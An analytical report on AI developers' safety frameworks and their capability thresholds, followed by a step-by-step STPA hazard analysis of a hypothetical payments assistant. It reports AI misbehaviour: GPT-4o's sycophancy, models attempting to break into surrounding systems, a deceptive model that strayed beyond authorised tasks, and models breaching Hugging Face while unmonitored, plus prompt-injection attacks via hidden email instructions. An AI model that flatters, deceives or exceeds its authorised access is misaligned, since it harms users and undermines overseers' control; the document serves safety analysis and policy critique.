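A threshold for AI research raised the same difficulty. Under the old policy, a model reached the level called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to identify the main ways the model might pursue its own aims and explain how it had reduced the danger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of these doubts, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous version.

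Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a doubling of the rate of AI progress. It also dropped the earlier promise to pause. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections but stopped using numbered levels for future models. The new policy added public safety goals and regular reports on risk.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite besides its concern about falling behind less careful competitors. Unclear test results were weak grounds for asking governments and other companies to act, and the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the protections required at the higher levels were also beyond any one company. RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

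Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities relevant to its higher thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have required the company to pause or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he reports that its leaders saw a reasonable probability of models crossing those thresholds within two years.

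Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Other companies may also cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. And Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to publish. But they came round to a fairly positive view of the change, because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would break.

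Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, although he credits it for admitting this before it had to act on the change. In a second post, he objects that the new policy doesn't require a model to pass any check before release. Where the policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also wants a threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the ability to double the pace of AI research, because the most dangerous period may already have started by the time a model reaches the higher level.

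Karnofsky replies to this sort of criticism that a rigid promise helps only if whoever wrote it predicted the future well. Otherwise, he says, it may force a company to put its effort into the wrong protections, or tempt staff to meet the letter of a rule they think unreasonable. He argues that a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would look like it was crying wolf, and that staff can describe risks more honestly when an unwelcome finding doesn't automatically stop the business. He concedes that Anthropic had let people think its promise was binding. A commenter under a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong goes further, recalling that employees described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

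People also disagree about whether Anthropic should have anticipated the trouble. In the comments on Mowshowitz's first post, one reader recalls critics warning that the criteria were too vague, and Anthropic answering that it would know the danger when it saw it. Another reader says they know of nobody who had offered clearer criteria that would have held up.

Karnofsky is persuasive about the pressure, which any company will feel if it both judges the test and bears the consequences of the result. But removing those consequences is only one remedy, and another is to have someone who doesn't bear them judge the test. Anthropic recommends outside judges for the whole industry, but its own policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow its work much because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two-week pause had another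 likely cause, so it is weak evidence against his prediction.

### How to spot a bad test or a convenient result

A test is saturated when models score at or near the maximum. It then can't distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it, and it gives no reassurance about the next model. By 2026, Anthropic's quick biology tests were saturated, and Astra had saturated ExploitBench. Developers often then rely more on expert opinion or hurry to replace the test. OpenAI's replacement had only 20 flaws in it and may soon be saturated too.

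The easiest way to detect rewording is to compare a policy's change log with the dates of model assessments. Anthropic dropped its lower AI research threshold two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule it out. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger, which came mainly from large numbers of people getting round its safeguards. That may well be right, and a developer should correct bad definitions. A change deserves more suspicion if it moves the newest model from near a threshold to well below it, or cancels work that would soon have been due. The change to the AI research threshold did both, although Anthropic had already published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

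A developer treats an unclear result as a pass when it admits that it can't confidently place a model below a threshold but applies only the safeguards required for models below it. Opus 4.6 came close to this, and would have been a clear example without the sabotage report. Anthropic with ASL-3, and OpenAI with Astra on 7 August, instead added protections because they couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Readers of a company's announcement can check whether it reports evidence that the model lacks a capability or only a failure to find evidence that the model has it.

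## What a decision that starts from capability misses

A developer can place a model correctly against every threshold in its policy and still release something that hurts people. Defenders of thresholds usually reply, as OpenAI does in a footnote to its framework, that the bar for severe harm is high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safety work covers lesser harms. When a threshold misses a harm it was never meant to catch, it is therefore fairer to ask whether anything else the developer did caught that harm than to fault the threshold.

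### Harms outside the chosen domains

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. At the time, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high enough rating for persuasion could in principle have stopped a release. In April 2025, the company took persuasion off the list. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now deals with persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

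OpenAI's reason was that persuasion risks don't meet its criteria. They probably fail the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, because a shift in public opinion can take months and may later reverse. That requirement suits the release of a pathogen much better than harms that build up slowly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's argument unpersuasive, writing that the company treats persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem and that it may not stay one.

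Five months after OpenAI's change, Google took the opposite approach and announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The two companies were building similar models and could read the same research, so the difference probably comes from what each was willing to call severe and measurable. Google's threshold is still high. It applies only to harm "at severe scale", and the lower Tracked levels that Google added in 2026 don't cover manipulation.

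OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in the governance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It lists harmful manipulation there as a systemic risk, but while it sets three tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, it sets none for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, since a persuasive paragraph may be harmless until somebody posts it from a thousand fake accounts, but such monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release.

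OpenAI's governance framework also sets a lower threshold for severity than its Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe only under the governance framework.

The argument for a short list is that staff act on it. Anthropic's work on weapons misuse supports this, if Karnofsky is right that the work depended on a definite public goal. A developer with forty thresholds would probably test for most of them badly. Nobody has shown that dropping persuasion from a list led to a severe harm.

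Even a long list can include only the dangers its writers have thought of. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", but the 2025 version dropped it, and the company now revises the framework when it learns of a new danger. Mowshowitz objects that the old category was valuable because nobody had to identify a threat before taking it seriously. He has a point, and the category could justify general precautions, such as a slower release, but testers couldn't use it to design a test.

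### What a model tends to do

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

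The update combined several changes to training. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the update.

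A capability threshold would not have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the model hadn't gained a dangerous ability. The case also counts against the argument that other policies cover what thresholds miss. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but the company had no test of whether the model followed it. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its only evidence was testers' impressions.

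Testing capability first still makes sense, because a model's capabilities limit the harm it can do, whatever its tendencies. Good behavior in a test gives less assurance, because the model may behave differently in use, especially if it can tell that it is being tested.

That ceiling is useful only when the harm requires a rare ability. Few people or models can help design a new pathogen, so a threshold for that ability separates the models that need strict safeguards from those that don't. But almost any current model can flatter a user or pay an invoice, so a threshold for either ability would put nearly every model in the same class. The differences that matter would all be in how the models tend to behave.

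A more capable model can behave better than a weaker one. When OpenAI set very hard tasks, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in more than half of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A developer that reserved its closest scrutiny for its most capable models could therefore overlook worse behaviour in a weaker one. A weaker model may do less damage, but it can still do harm, for example by telling a customer that an unpaid bill has been paid.

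Two models in the same class can also behave differently. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on coding tasks the newer models were more likely to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user hadn't asked for, though the rates were low in absolute terms. OpenAI's other testing found the problem, and the company told its customers, which is roughly how defenders of thresholds say the system should work.

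Their best evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model that OpenAI had designated Critical. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company planned to launch it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, where it would do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that it had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters (September 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

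OpenAI stopped this release because of tests of the model's tendencies. Capability alone probably wouldn't have stopped it, since OpenAI had already approved safeguards for releasing a model at its highest level of cyber ability. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no release test for a known bad tendency. Within seventeen months, it had cancelled a flagship product over several bad tendencies without changing any capability threshold.

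### Tools, permissions and setting

A capability score also depends on how testers set up the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do varies with its context, the prompt, its connected tools and the other software it works with. They consider the available methods for anticipating misuse immature, and find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

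OpenAI's prompt injection tests show how much a model's connections matter. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, hoping the model will obey them. On a scale where 1 means the model resisted every attack, Sol scored 1.000 against attacks arriving through connectors, which link it to a user's other accounts. It scored 0.910 against attacks arriving through search results and function calls, which models use to operate other software. Terra, a cheaper and less capable model from the same family, did better on the second set, at 0.946, and Luna, the smallest, scored 0.897.

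OpenAI classes all three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so the makers of the payments assistant can't use the classification to judge which model best resists a malicious email, or whether one connection is riskier than another. The tests use deliberately strong attacks, so 9% is not the failure rate to expect from ordinary mail. But the company needs some estimate of that rate, which the classification doesn't provide, before it connects a bank account.

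One proposal starts from these outside factors. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, set capability and propensity aside because researchers don't yet understand well how either contributes to a loss of control over AI. They examine three things that a deployer can change today:

- **Deployment context.** The deployer asks what the system is for and whether the setting is high-stakes, as a power grid or a military system would be. It also asks whether a failure could cascade into other systems.
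- **Affordances.** For each tool or connection, the deployer asks whether the task needs it, and then considers every action it would make possible, including the unwanted ones.
- **Permissions.** The deployer authorises only the actions that the task requires, following the old security principle of least privilege.

Stix and colleagues separate what a system has access to from what it has authority to do, while the broader meaning of "affordances" combines the two. For example, an assistant might need a connection to the bank to check a balance but have no authority to send money.

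Defenders can reply that developers do consider tools. They test models with the best supporting software they can find, because an attacker would use it, and OpenAI tailors its safeguards to how it will release a model as well as to the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* concedes that thresholds based on benchmarks can't account for every use of a model or every combination with other tools, and gives this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

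This answers the objection for misuse by attackers, where strong tools in testing stand in for whatever the attacker might have, but not for accidents. No general test can reproduce one company's bank connection, spending limits and confirmation screen, and the developer usually hasn't seen them. Leaving the analysis of accidents to the company building the product is reasonable if the company does it, but a company that takes "below the threshold" to mean "safe to connect to a bank" won't.

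### Abilities and agents in combination

Thresholds usually apply to one ability at a time, but a harm may need several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological attack has six stages and a model makes success 30% more likely at each. No single increase looks dramatic, but together they multiply the attack's overall chance of success by 1.3⁶, or about 4.8.

A tester can catch this by testing the whole task, as with the 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues propose as a cyber threshold. A model completes that test only if it has all the necessary abilities and can use them in sequence. But whole-task tests are much harder to build for biology, where nobody can let the test run to the end. They are also rare for attacks that cross domains, such as those that combine persuasion with hacking.

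Developers can protect against combinations without measuring them by putting obstacles at several points. OpenAI says it designed Sol's safeguards so that an attacker who completes one step towards severe harm will still fail at another. That helps with the invented attack above, provided the obstacles don't all fail for the same reason.

OpenAI and safety experts have disagreed over whether high cyber capability requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour by itself or only in combination with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that only the cyber category triggers these safeguards. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High in that category, and safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were required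 only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which this one had not demonstrated. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article on a later incident, gives both sides.

Long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's research categories, so it has no threshold. On OpenAI's reading, a safeguard therefore depended partly on an ability the company couldn't yet measure rigorously, and a developer can easily miss an ability it can't measure.

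A team of agents could fail even if each agent passed its own tests. For example, if one agent reads a company's mail and another makes its payments, a forged invoice may get through because the company gave neither of them the job of checking it. Developers could run their capability tests on teams, and for attacks on computer networks they probably should, since an attacker can run many copies of a model. But developers can't test every arrangement that customers will build.

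### Harm before the decision to deploy

OpenAI's newly released model Sol and a more capable model it had not released broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to the unreleased model, which only OpenAI staff could use. A decision about whether to deploy that model to the public could not have prevented the harm, because the model caused it without being released.

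OpenAI had classed Sol as High for cybersecurity on 9 July, reporting that in tests the GPT-5.6 models could not complete an attack on a well-defended target on their own. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether either model in the incident met the definition of Critical. But neither can have been rated Critical, because Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* confirms that Astra was not involved in the breach.

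Some critics think the classification was wrong. Tyler Johnson, the founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, though he conceded that the vague wording left room for dispute. If Johnson is right, the framework had a suitable threshold and OpenAI failed to apply it in time.

The classification may have mattered less than a simpler misjudgement. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This illustrates the main danger of putting capability first. A low estimate of the model's ability led the company to leave out a safeguard that would have been most useful if the estimate was wrong.

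OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The intrusion therefore required the ability to carry it out, a tendency to use such strategies, and an environment that the models could get out of.

Defenders of capability testing can point out that the tests had given warning. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes for the research group Epoch AI that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had led the group to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. On this view, the measurements were good, but OpenAI was slow to act on them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic said after the disclosure that it too had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations.

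Capability-first policies can cover development as well as release. Google, for example, now requires a safety case for large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. OpenAI responded to the incident with a capability rule. It now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The rule would have covered both models in the incident, but it still relies on OpenAI to judge correctly whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

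### Small rates across many users

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If a product harmed 1 in 10,000 of them, the number of people harmed would be

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000.

If the same share came to harm every week, there would be about 6.2 million cases a year. At that rate, a start-up with 50,000 users and the same model would harm five people a week. Both products would be in the same capability class, because the number of users doesn't change what the model can do.

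Rates this low are also hard to detect in testing. The number of trials needed for a 95% chance of observing at least one case is roughly three divided by the rate. The next table applies this to simulated users, assuming they resemble real users and the tester recognises the harm.

| Share of users harmed | People harmed out of 1.2 billion | Simulated users needed to see one case |
|---|---|---|
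| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | about 3 million |

An expert who spends a week talking to the model will almost certainly miss a harm in any of these rows. An early trial with a few thousand users will almost certainly miss it too, unless the harm is much more common among those users.

Whether 120,000 separate injuries count as severe depends on how a developer words its policy. If the injuries were grave, they would far exceed the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they would still have to meet its other criteria, such as being net new. The governance framework's example is deaths or losses "arising from a single incident", which wouldn't fit 120,000 people each harmed in a separate conversation at home.

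OpenAI does measure low rates by other means. Before releasing Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used automated graders to count violations of its content rules. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and used it to forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would break the rules on harassment. The method is far better for estimating such rates than a set of invented questions because it uses what people really ask.

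The simulation also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%. OpenAI judged that the rate remained low and met its safety bar. If 1.2 billion people each received one answer a week, that increase would mean 240,000 more such answers weekly. The real figure could be lower, because not everyone uses Sol and other safeguards would block some of the answers, or higher, because people often ask for more than one answer a week. Most of these answers would do little harm, and OpenAI may well have been right to accept the rate. But judging whether a rate is acceptable requires multiplying it by the number of users and considering how bad each case is.

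A defender can fairly say that this is ordinary product safety, and that companies can correct a common, mild harm after release. OpenAI started withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o within three days. But a company has to notice a harm before it can correct it, and GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users complained at once. A harm that reaches one user in 10,000, in private, may take much longer to notice, and some of the people harmed will not recover what they lost.

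### Which misses a longer list would cure

To separate the faults of the list from those of the ordering, suppose a developer had an accurate threshold for every dangerous ability. Any harm the developer could still miss would not be due to a gap in the list.

| What the developer missed | Would thresholds for more abilities catch it? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, or another omitted domain | Yes, if testers can measure the ability | A longer list |
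| Several modest abilities used together | Partly | Tests of the whole task |
| A bad tendency in a common ability | No | Behaviour tests that can block a release |
| Dangerous access or permissions | No | Analysis of the particular product |
| Unsafe behaviour by a team of agents | Rarely | Tests of the team as deployed |
| Harm during development | No | Earlier tests, monitoring and containment |
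| A low rate of harm among many users | No | A forecast rate multiplied by the number of users |

Capability-first procedures and hazard lists can both miss harm during development if they start too late. A team that listed hazards only just before a product launch would also have been too late for Hugging Face. The remedy is to start either procedure earlier.

Tendencies, access, team arrangements and user numbers can each change while the model's abilities stay the same, so a procedure that looks only at ability can't distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one, however good its tests are. Whether that leads to a bad release depends on what the developer does after assigning the capability class. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because it ran its alignment tests even though the model's class already had approved safeguards. It left the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion unmonitored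 because a low estimate of capability had made monitoring seem unnecessary. Starting from capability does the most harm in cases like the second, where the developer uses the class to decide whether to look further.

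## Listing hazards with STPA, step by step

A hazard-first team starts instead with the specific product. Before launch, the company selling the payments assistant knows which tools the model will have, what the approval screen will look like and roughly how many people have signed up. The team can use these facts to look for ways the product could hurt somebody, following the steps of STPA in order.

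### Accidents as failures of control

STPA rests on the view, described by Leveson and Thomas, that a system stays safe because people and machines keep it within limits, and that accidents happen when this control is inadequate. Someone gives the wrong command, or gives none, often because they are mistaken about the state of what they control. Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures instead, and have tried to prevent them by making each part more reliable.

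In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft on the runway, stayed closed as a result. The pilots assumed the reversers would open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment. Better switches might have prevented the accident, as might a clear signal to the pilots that the reversers were closed.

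A system can also remain in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone comes to harm. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024), a USENIX article about site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, describes an outage at Google in 2021. Google has a program that cuts the computing quota of any service that uses less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received notice of the coming cut. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage. An engineer checking for services whose pending quotas were too small would have had weeks to prevent it.

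STPA also makes the search for hazards systematic. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that AI companies' safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. People in a workshop on the payments assistant would probably think of forged invoices quickly, but they might never consider that the assistant could pay a bill twice because the bank was slow to reply. With a fixed set of questions for every command, the team has to consider the dull cases too, and a reviewer can see which questions nobody answered.

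Finally, the team can turn each dangerous command it finds into a rule that engineers can build and test, such as "do not pay an account that the user has not approved". "Be careful with invoices" would be too vague.

### Stage one: losses and hazards

The team first asks everyone with a stake in the assistant what they could not accept. Suppose the answers come down to four losses:

- **L1.** The user loses money.
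- **L2.** Strangers read the user's private correspondence.
- **L3.** The user loses an essential service, such as electricity or insurance.
- **L4.** The user's standing with friends, customers or an employer suffers.

The company could add other losses, such as damage to its reputation, and rank the whole list. The team then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, because people struggle to review a longer list or notice what is missing from it. The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, a condition the finished system has to meet.

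| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **H1.** Money leaves the account for a payee, or in an amount, that the user did not intend | L1 | Money leaves only for payees and amounts that the user intends |
| **H2.** A bill that the user wants paid is still unpaid after its due date | L1, L3 | Bills that the user wants paid reach the payee on time |
| **H3.** The assistant's payments leave too little for rent and other essentials | L1, L3 | The account always covers essential payments |
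| **H4.** Private mail reaches somebody the user did not choose | L2 | Mail goes only to people the user has chosen |
| **H5.** A message that the user would not endorse goes out in the user's name | L4 | Outgoing messages are ones the user would endorse |
| **H6.** The user's record of payments differs from the bank's | L1, L3 | The two records agree |

"The model misreads an invoice" does not belong in the table because it is a cause of H1, not a state of the whole system. Listing it would probably lead the team to concentrate on the model's reading ability and overlook other causes of H1. The word "unsafe" doesn't belong in the table either, because a hazard such as "the assistant makes an unsafe payment" would leave the team to work out later what makes a payment unsafe.

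A constraint can also cover what happens after a hazard occurs. For H1, the team might add that if money goes to the wrong payee, the system must detect the error and ask the bank to recall the payment.

### Stage two: the control structure

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. Each controller, whether a person, an organisation or software, has a process model, which is its internal picture of whatever it controls. The assistant's process model might include a list of unpaid bills.

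In the next table, the provider is the company that sells the assistant. A fuller diagram would also include the developer that supplies the model and the developer's commands, such as retiring an old version.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The assistant, and the bank directly | Connect an account; disconnect it; set a spending limit; approve a payment; reject a payment; pay a bill directly | The assistant's messages, bank statements |
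| Provider | The assistant | Write the standing instructions; choose the model version; grant tool permissions; set the approval rule; suspend one user's assistant; pause all payments; roll back an update | Activity logs, complaints |
| Assistant | The bank account and the mailbox | Make a payment; schedule one for later; cancel a scheduled payment; add a payee; move money between the user's accounts; send an email; forward an email; archive an email | Incoming mail, the bank's replies, the user's answers |
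| Bank | The money | Carry out a payment; hold it; refuse it; recall it | Balances, fraud checks, replies from other banks |

A controller in the diagram can send commands, but they may not arrive, and the recipient may not obey them. For example, the bank may refuse the assistant's payment, sometimes rightly.

Drawing the structure can expose flaws before the formal questions begin. Here, the user and the assistant can both pay the same bill, and unless each can see the other's payments, the supplier will sometimes be paid twice. The provider can pause all payments, but it may learn of misdirected payments only when customers complain, perhaps days later. Both problems come from missing feedback, so a model with higher capability scores would not fix them.

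### Stage three: unsafe control actions

For each control action, the team now asks whether a hazard could result if the controller withholds the action, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The table shows the answers for "make a payment", where the assistant is the controller.

| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
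|---|---|---|
| Withheld | **P1.** Does not pay a genuine bill that is due and that the user has authorised | H2 |
| Wrongly given | **P2.** Pays an invoice for something the user never ordered | H1 |
| Wrongly given | **P3.** Pays a genuine bill into an account that the supplier does not own | H1, H2 |
| Wrongly given | **P4.** Pays a bill that the user or the assistant has already paid | H1, H3 |
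| Wrongly given | **P5.** Pays more or less than the user owes | H1, H2 |
| Wrongly given | **P6.** Pays a bill that could wait when the account holds only enough for the rent | H3 |
| Mistimed | **P7.** Pays before the user has answered a request for approval | H1 |
| Mistimed | **P8.** Pays after the due date | H2 |
| Mistimed | **P9.** Pays before a transfer from the user's savings has arrived to cover the bill | H3 |
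| Wrong duration | **P10.** Keeps making a monthly payment after the user has cancelled the subscription | H1 |
| Wrong duration | **P11.** Stops monthly repayments before the user has cleared the debt | H2 |

A single transfer has no duration, so the last question applies only to regular payments. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts to check every "not applicable". A team that thought only of single transfers would have missed P10 and P11.

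Each entry includes the circumstances that make the payment dangerous, because nobody would build a payment tool if payments were always dangerous. The entry should describe the actual circumstances, even if the assistant's records are wrong, so P2 concerns an invoice for something the user never ordered. Stage four covers why the assistant might treat that invoice as genuine.

The team should keep P5 on the list even if the provider has already set a spending cap. The cap might be too high or might not work, and the provider would still prefer an assistant that pays the right amount. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so an existing safeguard is no reason to leave out an entry.

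Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but the team still has to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe. Someone who had never heard of invoice fraud could answer all four questions and leave out P3.

### Stage four: loss scenarios

The team then asks how each unsafe action could happen, and how a correct command could still lead to a hazard. This is harder than filling in the table. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly because new analysts may get stuck at this stage and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

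The fault may lie in any of four places. For a genuine bill where the money ends up in the wrong account, as in P3, the scenarios might be:

- **The controller's decision.** The bank warns that the account name does not match the supplier, but the standing instructions direct the assistant to finish urgent bills without bothering the user.
- **The feedback.** The bank checks the name and finds the mismatch, but the connection passes on only the word "accepted".
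- **The path of the command.** The assistant sends the right account number, and the payment tool replaces it with an old one from the user's saved payees.
- **The controlled process.** The bank receives the right instruction and credits the wrong account.

A capability test of the bare model would reveal none of these. The first depends on instructions the provider wrote, and the other three occur outside the model. To cover deliberate attacks, the team also asks how somebody could forge, alter, block or intercept each command and piece of feedback. For example, the team records a forged email with new bank details as false feedback.

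*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) shows how Google's engineers examine why an engineer might fail to withdraw a faulty software update. They ask why the engineer would leave the update in place despite seeing the errors, and then why the errors might not be visible. One answer to the first question is that two teams share responsibility for responding to alerts and each expects the other to act.

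Their main example is a flaw in Google Maps. Google received lists of road closures from an outside supplier. Its software compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the differences to the map. If a new closure failed to reach the map, the next comparison would show no difference, so the software would never send it again. Drivers would then see a closed road as open, even though every component had worked as designed. The engineers found the flaw with STPA and fixed it before it caused an incident.

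The payments assistant could have the same flaw. Suppose it marks a bill as paid as soon as it sends the instruction. If the bank then refuses the payment, the assistant will not try again, and the user will think the bill is paid until the electricity company writes to say it isn't.

### From an unsafe action to a release condition

The team turns an unsafe action into a requirement by writing a rule against it. It then turns the requirement into a release condition by adding a test and the result the product must achieve before launch. The next table shows both steps for two entries, with illustrative numbers.

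| Unsafe action | Safety requirement | Release condition | If the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P3.** Pays a genuine bill into an account that the supplier does not own | The assistant must not pay an account that the user has not approved for that supplier | In 3,000 simulated attempts to pay an unapproved account, including attempts prompted by instructions hidden in emails, no payment goes through | Release without payments, so that the assistant can only read the balance |
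| **P1.** Does not pay a genuine bill that is due | If an authorised bill is still unpaid two working days before its due date, the assistant must alert the user | In 300 simulated cases, including refused payments and payments awaiting approval, the user gets the alert on time in all of them | Delay automatic payment of bills for essential services |

If the simulations are realistic, passing the first test would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, while passing the second would give the same confidence only that it is below about 1%. The company might accept the looser standard for late fees because they cost less than a stolen deposit, but it should reconsider that standard for users who could lose their heating.

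The first requirement is much easier to meet if the payment tool enforces it. The tool could block payments to any account that is not on the user's approved list, regardless of the model's output. The company would then mostly be testing a simple piece of software, and would not have to rely on the model to detect every forgery.

However, this safeguard makes P1 more likely. When a supplier really does change banks, the tool will hold the payment until the user approves the new account, and a user on holiday may not see the request. A team that had listed only fraud could have missed that the safeguard makes an unpaid electricity bill more likely. Because every release condition traces back to an unsafe action and a hazard, the team can see which other unsafe actions and hazards to check when it adds a safeguard.

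### The workload

The assistant's control structure has 25 control actions: six for the user, seven for the provider, eight for the assistant and four for the bank. Asking four questions about each makes 100 questions before anyone writes a scenario. "Make a payment" alone produced 11 unsafe actions. Even at an average of four per control action, the team would have 100 unsafe actions, and looking in four places for the cause of each would add 400 questions.

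A team can cut this down by concentrating on the worst losses. Mylius suggests doing so at stage three, by pursuing only the unsafe actions that could lead to a chosen loss. Analysts still need a detailed control structure first, so this saves work only fairly late in the process. For the assistant, a team short of time might start with the unsafe actions that could empty the account and leave those that could send embarrassing emails until later.

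Mylius expects that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. Much of an analysis should also be reusable for later products. Language models could do some of the work, because the method divides it into small, well-defined tasks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used one model to draft scenarios and another to group them. They caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

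In the USENIX article, Falzone puts the effort at engineer-weeks per system for some of Google's most complex systems. That is modest for a large company about to connect a product to its customers' bank accounts, but harder for a start-up with three engineers. Unlike a capability test of the underlying model, the work also does not automatically carry over to other products built on that model.

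### Failure modes, HAZOP and fault trees

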